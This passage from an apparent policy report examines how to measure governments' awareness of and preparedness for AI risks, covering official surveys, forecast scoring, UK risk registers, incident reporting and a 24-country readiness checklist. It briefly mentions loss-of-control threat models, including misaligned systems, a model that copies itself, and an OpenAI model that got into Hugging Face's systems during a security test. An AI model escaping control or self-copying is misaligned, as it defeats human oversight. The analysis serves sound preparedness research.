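The difference between the two questions could explain the gap without any such failure. One was about whether something is possible, while the other had respondents choose their top three threats. Adversaries' misuse of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of respondents, automated disinformation for 51%, and two other threats for 39% each. If everyone chose three, these four threats accounted for two-thirds of all choices. The results don't distinguish a respondent who thought inference was serious but ranked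 it fourth from one who thought it harmless. Some may also have seen it mainly as an advantage, since the summary page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* lists this kind of analysis as AI's top value for intelligence work.

Top-three lists can also make a risk look more severe than specialists think it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when everyone picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

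IST could test its explanation by asking respondents to rate the severity of each threat separately and then describe how an adversary might use such inferences against a particular agency. A respondent who rated the threat low and could not describe any such use would fit IST's explanation, while one who described one well and still rated the threat low would have made a judgement about priorities.

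### Legislators and local officials

Other recent surveys of officials deal mostly with AI as a tool for office work. In March 2026, a regular anonymous poll of the Ohio legislature asked six questions about AI, and 40 members replied. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73% supported federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans. These answers don't measure understanding, since an undecided member may know a great deal about the subject.

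ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace* describes a survey of about 2,000 state and local government employees, and Croce and Siddiki's *What Municipalities Really Want* surveys 52 municipal leaders in New York State. Both focus on AI tools at work. In a University of Maryland survey of local governments, 76.5% of 574 respondents named a lack of AI awareness or understanding as one of the most urgent barriers to adopting AI. Training staff to use a chatbot would lower that barrier without teaching them anything about catastrophic risks.

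Low response rates are an old problem in this field. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole, apart from having slightly more Republicans. But legislators unusually interested in AI could have been much more likely to reply, and comparing party and other background traits would not reveal that bias.

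### Scoring forecasts and factual answers

A forecast becomes a test once the event has either happened or failed to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

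Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Suppose a forecaster says *f* for a group of events that happen with frequency *p*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

The same score can measure knowledge of facts if people state how likely they think each statement is to be true. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) used it to test 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, mostly about current military, economic and political affairs. The average score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

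The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Under the formula above, these answers score about 0.35 on average, while answers of 57% would have scored about 0.25. Overconfidence could be partly corrected. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier groups' mistakes averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

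An evaluator could use the same format for statements about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, could supply many of the answers.

Some forecasts about AI can already be scored. For the 2025 mathematics olympiad result, a forecast at the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, and one at the domain experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 (lower is better). One surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster, but the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

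Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change across all the tournament's resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. A test for officials needs the same comparison, because someone who follows that rule can score well in a quiet period.

Forecasts over a single year can be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and an actual result of 40.7%. But the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill that a security ministry would probably have cared about more.

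The wording of a question determines what counts as a correct forecast. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

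Brier scores are least informative about rare catastrophes. If no catastrophe occurs, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. That difference would barely affect an average over many questions, but a fivefold difference in risk could justify very different budgets.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who answer surveys about AI tend to be interested in it, much like the parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI. In the IST survey, 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Many of them thought that the wider national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress, so their answers are a poor guide to what that community knows. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored an invitation to a large survey of AI researchers, told Scientific American that such surveys may also over-represent junior people who receive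 less email.

The test of NATO officials largely avoided this problem. Four military education programmes included the test in their core courses and gave each participant feedback, and participation exceeded 90% in most cohorts. Governments could do the same with questions about AI in staff colleges and in training for new legislators.

The IST results also combine former and serving officials. A retired general may speak more freely but no longer gives orders and may not have seen the latest intelligence. Separate figures would show whether serving officials are better or worse informed than former ones.

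Small changes in a question can alter the answer. In the study of NATO officials, half of a group estimated the probability that a statement was true, for example that one terrorist organisation had killed more civilians than another, and the other half did the same for the opposite statement. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A survey that asks only for the chance that AI *will* escape control may therefore get somewhat inflated answers, and asking half the respondents for the chance that it *will not* would show by how much.

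Definitions of harm make a larger difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, their median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. IST's threshold of 10 million deaths falls between these two levels of harm, so readers can learn little about which group is more worried by comparing the headline percentages.

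### When there is no agreed answer

Average expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for a known answer when officials are asked to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on AGI. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047. An official who answered 2047 could have been marked wrong against the 2022 survey, even though that became the experts' median a year later.

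One reply is that officials should know about the disagreement itself. Surveyors could ask them whether the IST respondents' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI within ten years were mostly below 10%, mostly above 50%, or widely spread. The estimates were widely spread, and a minister who doesn't know this may treat one adviser's number as settled science.

Such questions need to name a group and a date, because panels differ in their leading concerns. In the IST survey, the leading concern was misuse by adversaries. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of specialists in European AI governance, the leading concern for democratic societies was concentration of power, selected by 55%.

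Officials could also learn to answer "experts disagree" to every question. To prevent this, test designers should include claims that the evidence has settled, and ask what experts disagree about where they do. The IST respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. An official who understands the dispute should be able to say what such a sign might look like and why a government might miss it.

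## Official risk assessments and the government's own means of finding out

Official risk assessments are better evidence of what a state understands than speeches or survey answers, because departments contribute to the text and planners keep using it after its writers have left. Speeches and survey answers are evidence about individuals, who take their knowledge with them when they leave office. The most common kind of assessment is the risk register, a list of the risks a state plans for, usually ranked by likelihood and impact.

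An entry in a risk register doesn't show that any particular minister has read it. In Britain, departmental officials write the assessments, the Cabinet Office compiles them, and senior officials and ministers approve the result. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office unit in charge, was only "pretty sure" that departments cleared their final assessments with their secretaries of state, according to the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021).

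### Six questions to ask of a document

An evaluator can ask the same questions of any official assessment.

1. Is the risk listed? The evaluator should look for the specific danger, since an entry on "AI" may be about lost jobs or about a model that escapes its developer's control.
2. Does the text describe a path to harm? A chain of events from the technology to the injury shows more understanding than a name does.
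3. Does it give a likelihood or a time horizon? Later readers can compare these with what happened.
4. Does it name an owner? A department that must answer for a risk has a reason to keep learning about it.
5. Has anyone revised the entry? If the wording stays the same while the technology changes, officials may have stopped thinking about it.
6. Does a later decision cite it? A budget or law that relies on the assessment is the best evidence that somebody used it.

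Adding the answers into a score out of six would be a mistake, because listing a risk requires almost nothing of a government, while a decision that relies on the entry may require a great deal.

### The UK's register and its AI scenarios

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 89 risks and describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, meaning the worst plausible version after assessors have set aside highly unlikely variations. It also scores most risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) replaced the 2025 edition on 14 July 2026.

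AI is not one of the 89 risks. The register covers acute risks, distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The 2025 register's short passage on AI mentions misinformation and lost competitiveness as possible effects, but not loss of control. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks.

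The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives a fuller official account of AI risk. It describes five possible futures and warns that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". The table applies the six questions to the registers and the scenarios.

| Question | National Risk Register, 2025 and 2026 | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
|---|---|---|
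| Listed? | AI in general, as a chronic risk | Yes, including AI systems operating outside human control |
| Path to harm? | Brief, for example that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch | Yes, in narrative form |
| Likelihood or horizon? | Both for acute risks, neither for AI | A horizon of 2030, but no likelihoods |
| Owner? | A lead department for each acute risk | Outside the exercise, which leaves out UK policy responses |
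| Revised? | Yes, in 2026 | Yes, from a set developed in 2023 |
| Cited in a later decision? | Departments plan for acute risks, but a chronic listing triggers no emergency plan | The office reports wide use but names no decision |

In "Take-Off", the most dangerous of the five futures, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. Developers neglect safety as they race one another, and misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, pose severe risks. The scenario is good evidence that parts of the British state understand how control of AI might be lost, but weaker evidence of what ministers understand, because the document is expressly not a statement of policy.

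For the 2023 set, officials chose five uncertain factors with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They eliminated the incoherent ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The 2026 revision was substantial. The office separated job losses from the adoption of AI, making six factors, and rewrote the evidence behind all of them. The new evidence includes work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

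Publication dates are a poor guide to when officials learned of something. The government didn't publish the 2023 scenarios until April 2025, so an evaluator who relied on that date would date officials' awareness well over a year too late.

The register assigns responsibility but has no acute AI scenario. Mengesha and colleagues argue that its method excludes AI scenarios that are hard to predict. *AI Scenarios 2030* explores acute AI scenarios, but it does not assign responsibility or work out what the government must be able to do in them.

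The UK government has partly connected chronic risks to emergency planning. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), departments responsible for an acute risk must show at every update how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. This should work for AI misuse, because the department responsible for cyberattacks can describe how AI makes them worse, but the register has no obvious entry where a department would cover loss of control of AI.

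### How an entry rule can exclude a known risk

Governments limit what goes into a risk register, because planners can't use a list of everything that might go wrong. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence a methodology document that contains two such limits. The risk had to have a credible possibility of occurring within two years. There also generally had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would occur in the next year, although the rule allowed other credible evidence instead.

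Many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe would exceed the likelihood floor. The lower of the Forecasting Research Institute's two median estimates is 1% by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is about 1 in 2,400 a year, or roughly 40 times the floor. The chance for next year could be much lower if most of the danger comes later.

The requirement for the time horizon is harder to meet. A horizon shorter than the time needed to prepare will leave out risks until it is too late to finish preparing for them. Suppose officials think no AI system will be able to escape human control for the next three years, but see a 20% chance of an escape in the five years after that. A two-year horizon would exclude this risk, even if drafting a law and training a response team would take three years.

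The UK government has changed the time horizon of its risk assessments more than once. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered the next five years but left technological advances out of its risk matrices. By 2019 the horizon was two years, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. The 2025 and 2026 registers assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, so Mengesha and colleagues' description of a two-year limit is out of date for accidents and natural hazards.

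Using two horizons also affects the scores. If a risk has a constant yearly probability *p*, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A risk with a 2% yearly chance has a 4.0% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five. On the register's scale, 1–5% scores 3 and 5–25% scores 4. An AI-assisted attack with that yearly chance would score 3 because it is assessed over two years, while an equally likely AI accident would score 4 because it is assessed over five. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats can change quickly, but a reader comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the accident is more likely in any given year.

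British officials knew about the risk of losing control of AI long before the national risk register could include it. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that the government's first National AI Strategy said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (House of Lords, 2023), a member of the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee recalled joining in the hope of examining existential risks from technologies such as AI. The committee found that the government's risk assessment system rarely looked more than two years ahead.

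The mismatch remained in 2026. In February, the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to adding them. He said the current register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios. An evaluator who read only the national register would not have known that the government had identified these scenarios. But Jarvis gave no likelihood, horizon or revision date for the department's entry, so his answer settles only the first of the six questions.

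A lead UK Government department plans for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment. Any risk left out of the assessment, as chronic risks now are, has to come to planners' attention some other way.

The government has a reasonable defence of its narrow list. It treats the listed risks as a representative sample and prepares for consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. This approach works less well when the response depends on the cause, as it would with an AI model that had copied itself.

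A government may also leave a risk out of its public register to keep it secret. The UK government groups some of its most sensitive risks together and doesn't publish others, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the government is unaware of the risk unless another document explains the omission.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The entry would have done well on most of the six questions, since it was prominent, included a detailed scenario and influenced national planning. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that governments around the world regarded the British system as a gold standard.

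Until 2023 the planners based the worst-case pandemic on an influenza-like illness because they assumed that a plan for influenza would largely suit any disease that spreads through the respiratory tract. Such diseases do have much in common. They pass quickly between people who are close together, and few easy countermeasures are available at the start.

The assumption failed because people without symptoms could spread COVID-19, and a plan that relies on finding and isolating people with symptoms will miss them. Officials had also underestimated how many people a coronavirus outbreak could kill. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords (2023) that his committee had heard a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, in January 2023, about 211,000 people had died.

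Responsibility for biological risks had also weakened. A board of senior officials was meant to oversee those that involved more than one department and report to a subcommittee of the National Security Council. Ministers had used that subcommittee to approve the 2019 risk assessment, but the government disbanded it in July 2019, months before the pandemic.

In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, on resilience and preparedness, concluded that the UK had planned for the wrong pandemic. A government can therefore list a general danger in its risk register and still misunderstand the form it will take. To check for this mistake, an evaluator can change one assumption in the official scenario and ask whether the response would still work. For example, the evaluator could assume that people carrying a pandemic disease have no symptoms, or that a cyberattack is carried out by an AI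 model that has copies elsewhere and no person directing it.

The government has since widened its scenario to cover all five routes of transmission, according to the progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The 2026 register puts the likelihood of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen within five years at 5–25% and assumes that up to half the population would fall ill.

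The fatality scale in the 2025 register is less informative for catastrophic risks, because anything above 1,000 deaths gets the maximum score of 5. A disaster that killed 100 people would score 3. An industrial accident that killed 1,500 would get the same score as COVID-19 or the AI catastrophe in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, which would kill at least 10 million.

A named owner doesn't guarantee a working plan. Severe space weather has been in the UK's risk register for years, and the science department now coordinates the response to it. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government still did not fully understand how sectors planned to respond, and that the sectors had done little to test their plans through exercises.

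### Measuring the capacity to find out

A government can only include dangers it knows about in its risk assessments. The companies that build AI models hold much of the evidence about the dangers of AI, so a government's awareness depends partly on its own ability to investigate. In the UK, much of this ability lies with the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

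| Part of the capacity | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Filled technical posts, by speciality | A large team may have no biologists |
| Access before release | Share of major models tested before launch, and days allowed | Testers may see a different version from the one released |
| Incident reports | Reports received, and the delay before each arrived | More reports may mean better detection rather than more danger |
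| Independence | Share of important findings that staff made or reproduced themselves | Staff may still use tools or data from the developer |

A budget is a weaker indicator than any of these, because most of it might go on computing power while specialist posts stay empty. A measure of access should record how long the institute had with each model, as well as whether it had access at all. An institute that tested eight of the year's ten major models before release would have 80% coverage, but with only two days for each, it could have missed abilities that take weeks to draw out.

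Several laws now require companies to report serious AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, whose reporting duty has applied since August 2026, and a California law that has applied since January 2026. A New York law will follow in January 2027. They point out that each law rests on the assumption that whoever receives the reports can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. A count of reports should therefore be accompanied by the share the government investigated and how long those investigations took.

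An evaluator can estimate how many incidents a government is missing if it has two separate sources, such as company reports and its own monitoring. The method comes from wildlife biology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = (found by source A × found by source B) / found by both

If companies report 20 incidents, government staff find 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists together contain 25 incidents, so the government is probably missing about five. The estimate assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents are probably easier for both companies and government staff to notice, which would make the estimate too low. Incidents that a company hides and the government has no means of detecting would be missing from both lists.

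Independence matters most when a developer has a reason to play down a problem. In RAND's European crisis exercise, the government had to rely on the developer's account of a model's risks. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar difficulty outside exercises. Developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the thresholds differ substantially between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. An evaluator should ask whether the government could have discovered that a company's statement was false.

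Real incidents can provide a check on a government's ability to find things out. For example, an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in 2026, and researchers could compare when each government learned of it and from what source. A government that heard from its own staff, or from a confidential report, had a better capacity to find out than one that read about it in the news.

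International reports reduce each country's need to start from scratch. Any government can read the preliminary report that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI issued in July 2026, so its existence doesn't show that one government is better informed than another. An evaluator would need to know whether officials had used the report, and whether anyone on their staff could check its conclusions and apply them to their own country.

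### Is a testing institute awareness or preparedness?

An institute's staff, budget and access to models are part of preparedness, but its findings count towards awareness once they reach people who can act on them, in a form those people understand.

An evaluator could measure whether an institute's findings reach decision-makers by taking a sample of its serious findings and recording when staff made each one, when someone with the power to act learned of it, and what that person did. If 9 of 12 findings reached such a person, after a median of three weeks, the institute would have helped inform the government, though too slowly for an emergency. If only one did, the government could still be ignorant of the risks even if the institute had a large technical staff.

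The person who can act on a finding is sometimes outside government. If the institute's testers tell a developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, the institute has prevented harm without any minister hearing about it. An evaluator should count this as a success for preparedness but record ministers' awareness separately, since the fix adds nothing to it.

In Britain, the testers have at least one way to inform other departments. The AI Security Institute worked with the Government Office for Science on *AI Scenarios 2030*, and the office wants the whole government to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, with briefings and workshops to spread them. This can improve general understanding over months, but a finding that a particular model had escaped would need to reach a minister within hours.

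Jarvis's answer to Parliament shows that the Cabinet Office at least knew of the science department's work on loss of control. Officials commonly draft such replies, so the answer is weak evidence of what the minister himself understood. A decision that relied on the work would be stronger evidence. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, the UK can currently prepare for an acute AI emergency only through the National Capabilities Assessment, a separate review of what the government can do in a crisis. They found no body named as responsible for working out which capabilities would be needed across departments in an AI emergency.

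## Checking for laws, responsible bodies, plans and budgets

In the checklist method, researchers answer the same set of yes-or-no questions about each country's laws, responsible bodies, plans and budgets. For example, they check whether the government has named a body to handle AI emergencies, which anyone can look up if the government has published it. The World Internet Conference used this method in its November 2026 assessment of 24 countries. The assessment has six dimensions, such as technical safety and evaluation, divided into 22 indicators. Researchers assessed each indicator using a set of yes-or-no facts, 130 in all.

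Laws, bodies and standards had to exist on 31 August 2026 to count. Actions such as investigations and exercises had to take place between 1 January 2024 and that date. The assessment excluded military uses of AI.

### Who carried out the assessment

The conference's AI committee ran the project under Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), more than 50 outside experts and academics discussed the report's framework in Beijing and online in March. Contributors included European researchers, the British Standards Institution, and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. All members of the writing group came from the conference's staff or Chinese academic institutions.

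The conference has close links to the Chinese state. The World Internet Conference (2024) says it was founded as an international organisation in July 2022, and names China's national computer emergency team, Alibaba and Tencent among its six founders. The World Internet Conference (2023) lists its chair as Zhuang Rongwen, the minister in charge of China's internet regulator. In the South China Morning Post, Li (2022) described the new organisation as part of Beijing's efforts to promote its vision of cyberspace.

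China is one of the 24 countries, so the assessors may have had a reason to be generous to it. But they published their assessment rules in full, so a sceptic can look up a country's laws and recheck its result. They also didn't combine the results into country scores or a ranking. The choice of questions is harder to check for bias. Most of the questions about rules cover only rules that name AI, so a country that relied on its courts and general safety law would do badly even if that approach worked well.

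### From facts to tiers

For each indicator, a country gets one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Each tier above D requires a particular combination of facts, and the country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, regardless of how many facts are true of it in total. The indicator on laws and policies, for example, has ten facts.

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
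| S | An AI law covering all sectors, binding duties for general-purpose or generative models, legal provisions on AI-generated content, a national strategy, an ethics code, and a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific AI product |
| A | At least one of six kinds of AI legislation, and an official investigation of, or decision on, a specific AI product |
| B | At least one of the six kinds of legislation |
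| C | A national strategy and an ethics code |
| D | Less than tier C requires |

Suppose a country has a national AI strategy and an ethics code, which put it in tier C. Its parliament then passes a binding rule requiring companies to label AI-generated images. Provisions on synthetic content are one of the six kinds of legislation, so the country moves up to B. When its data-protection authority opens an investigation into a chatbot, the country reaches A, with four of the ten facts.

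A second country might have a strategy, an ethics code and all six kinds of legislation, but no regulator that has ever acted on a specific product. It would stay in tier B with eight facts. The tier rules would place it behind the first country, even though it would be far ahead on a simple count of facts, because no amount of legislation can make up for the lack of any recorded use.

The rules are less convincing when they accept weak evidence. One of the six kinds of legislation is a dedicated AI law that is not yet in force or imposes no duties, and even a bill that has only been submitted to the legislature counts. A country with one such bill and one investigation, perhaps into how a chatbot handles personal data, would therefore reach tier A, which the assessors describe as "relatively stable arrangements". Neither the bill nor the investigation would show that the government could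 deal with a model that helps people make pathogens.

### What the 24 countries had

The assessors gave the highest tiers, S and A, most often for institutions and least often for accountability. Across four indicators and 24 countries, about 49 of the 96 assessments of institutions (51%) were in these tiers, compared with 27% for accountability.

| Dimension | Share in tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
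|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 countries) | Governing structures and resources (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Risk monitoring (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by companies (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
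| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Sixteen countries have stable risk monitoring and six have stable incident reporting, which suggests that governments more often publish warnings than collect reports from the companies involved. Some of the difference, however, comes from the standards set for each indicator. For tier A in monitoring, a country needs an official body responsible for it, a risk report, and either regular publication or at least one warning since 2024. Tier A in incident reporting is harder to reach because it requires a legal duty to report, as well as an official channel and a public record that officials dealt with a specific incident.

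For cross-border work, a country can reach tier A only if it has taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and only seven countries had done so. The assessment records that an exercise took place, but not how well anyone performed in it.

About 10 of the 24 countries reached tier A for emergency plans. Tier A required a plan that covers AI, an exercise or a real response since 2024, and some evidence of coordination between agencies, review or recovery. The definition of an AI incident includes infringements of rights and loss of property, so a government could meet the requirement for a real response by handling a deepfake fraud. That would give it little practice for shutting down a model that had copied itself.

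The 24 results are also not fully independent, because France, Germany and Italy each get credit for European Union regulations that apply directly to them. When six countries meet a condition, three of them could be meeting it through the same EU law.

### Awareness and preparedness in the same list

The assessors define governance readiness as how prepared a country is to address frontier AI risks, but their 22 indicators cover more than that. The table groups ten of them by what each is mainly evidence of.

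| Indicator | Mainly evidence of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | Awareness | Official risk reports and warnings show what a state body knows |
| Safety research and risk assessment | Awareness | National reports on AI risk show understanding, though the research staff are also a capacity to find out |
| Laws and policies | Preparedness | Legal duties give regulators something to enforce |
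| Controls on deployment | Preparedness | They include powers to suspend or withdraw a system |
| Incident reporting | Preparedness | It is a means of finding out about harm |
| Emergency response | Preparedness | It covers plans, coordination and recovery |
| Setting standards | Neither | Any national AI standard counts, whatever its subject |
| Taking part in international bodies | Neither | Officials can attend meetings and sign statements without learning or preparing much |
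| Recognition of certificates and cross-border disputes | Neither | It mostly concerns trade in AI services and the enforcement of ordinary rules |
| Public participation and AI literacy | Neither | It concerns what the public knows and can say |

Some of these are debatable. For example, a standard for testing dangerous capabilities would be part of preparedness, but the indicator doesn't distinguish it from a standard on terminology.

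Countries did best on setting standards, risk monitoring and taking part in international bodies. Under this classification, none of the three is mainly evidence of preparedness. A much smaller share of countries reached the top two tiers for incident reporting and deployment controls, which a government would need in an emergency. Averaging all 22 indicators would therefore make countries look better prepared than the preparedness indicators alone would.

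### Rules that exist and rules that someone applies

Checklists based on public documents are easier to verify than surveys because a second researcher can read the same statute. The World Internet Conference's assessors mainly used original laws, government announcements and official membership lists, and used news reports only as leads. For each fact, they recorded the evidence's publisher, title, date and web address.

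They also refused to treat the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone applies it. For example, the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models had applied for a year before the European Commission gained the power, on 2 August 2026, to investigate or fine anyone for breaking them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside safety-regulated products from August 2028.

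A checklist that recorded only that the EU has an AI law would miss these differences. A better one would give, for each duty, the dates when legislators adopted it, when companies had to comply, when a regulator could enforce it and when a regulator first did so.

The Commission's AI Office first used its new powers within weeks, when it sent model providers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Both dates fall just before the World Internet Conference's cut-off, so the disagreement doesn't affect the answer here. With a cut-off of 26 August, the answer would have depended on which source the researcher read.

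A yes-or-no answer can also depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. Mondaq describes a request for information as a preliminary step before formal proceedings, which one assessor might count as an investigation and another might not. The Commission has not named the companies that received its questions about safety and security. Because the indicator on laws and policies requires action on a specific AI product, an assessor with only public documents might have to answer no, even though regulators were questioning the developers of some of the most advanced models.

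### When a search finds nothing

In the World Internet Conference's assessment, "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They warn that an arrangement may still exist, and that governments differ in how much they publish and how easy their websites are to use. Rich countries had higher readiness overall, but some of their lead may come from publishing the same arrangements better.

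How much a failed search should lower one's confidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *h* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the arrangement exists, and *d* the chance that a search would find it if it did. If searches never produce false finds, then

chance that it exists after a failed search = *h*(1 − *d*) / (*h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h*)

A checklist records "no" whenever a search finds nothing, but a failed search is stronger evidence against the existence of a law than of a secret emergency plan. Suppose each has a 50% chance of existing. Governments publish their laws, so a search might find 95% of those that exist, and a failed search would lower the chance that the law exists to about 5%. If a search would find only 30% of secret emergency plans, a failed search would lower the chance that the plan exists to only about 41%.

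Secrecy therefore lowers scores most for the arrangements that would matter most in a crisis. An evaluator could estimate *d* by asking a few cooperative governments to list their plans and exercises in confidence, then counting how many of these a public search had already found.

It would also help to use three answers instead of two: confirmed, confirmed absent, and not found. An official's statement in parliament that no emergency plan covers AI is much stronger evidence of absence than an empty search result. Using three answers would also show readers the range of possible totals. If 6 countries were confirmed to have a plan, 8 were confirmed to have none, and no plan was found for another 10, the true number would be between 6 and 16.

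The assessors counted only rules that specifically addressed or mentioned AI, so they excluded general cybersecurity and data-protection rules. A broad emergency power that allowed a minister to disconnect a data centre would also not count. This restriction makes the results easier to interpret as evidence of attention to AI, but it understates preparedness. It probably does so more for AI-enabled cyberattacks and pathogens than for loss of control, where Mengesha and colleagues found that general emergency capacity would help least.

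A second list could cover general powers. For each power, a lawyer would say whether it authorizes the act in question, such as ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer, and how confident they are that a court would agree.

### What the existence of a body leaves out

One of the 130 facts is whether a country has a national AI safety institute, and the United States has one. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. According to two former officials, the government had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.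 Critics feared this might lead to altered or suppressed findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

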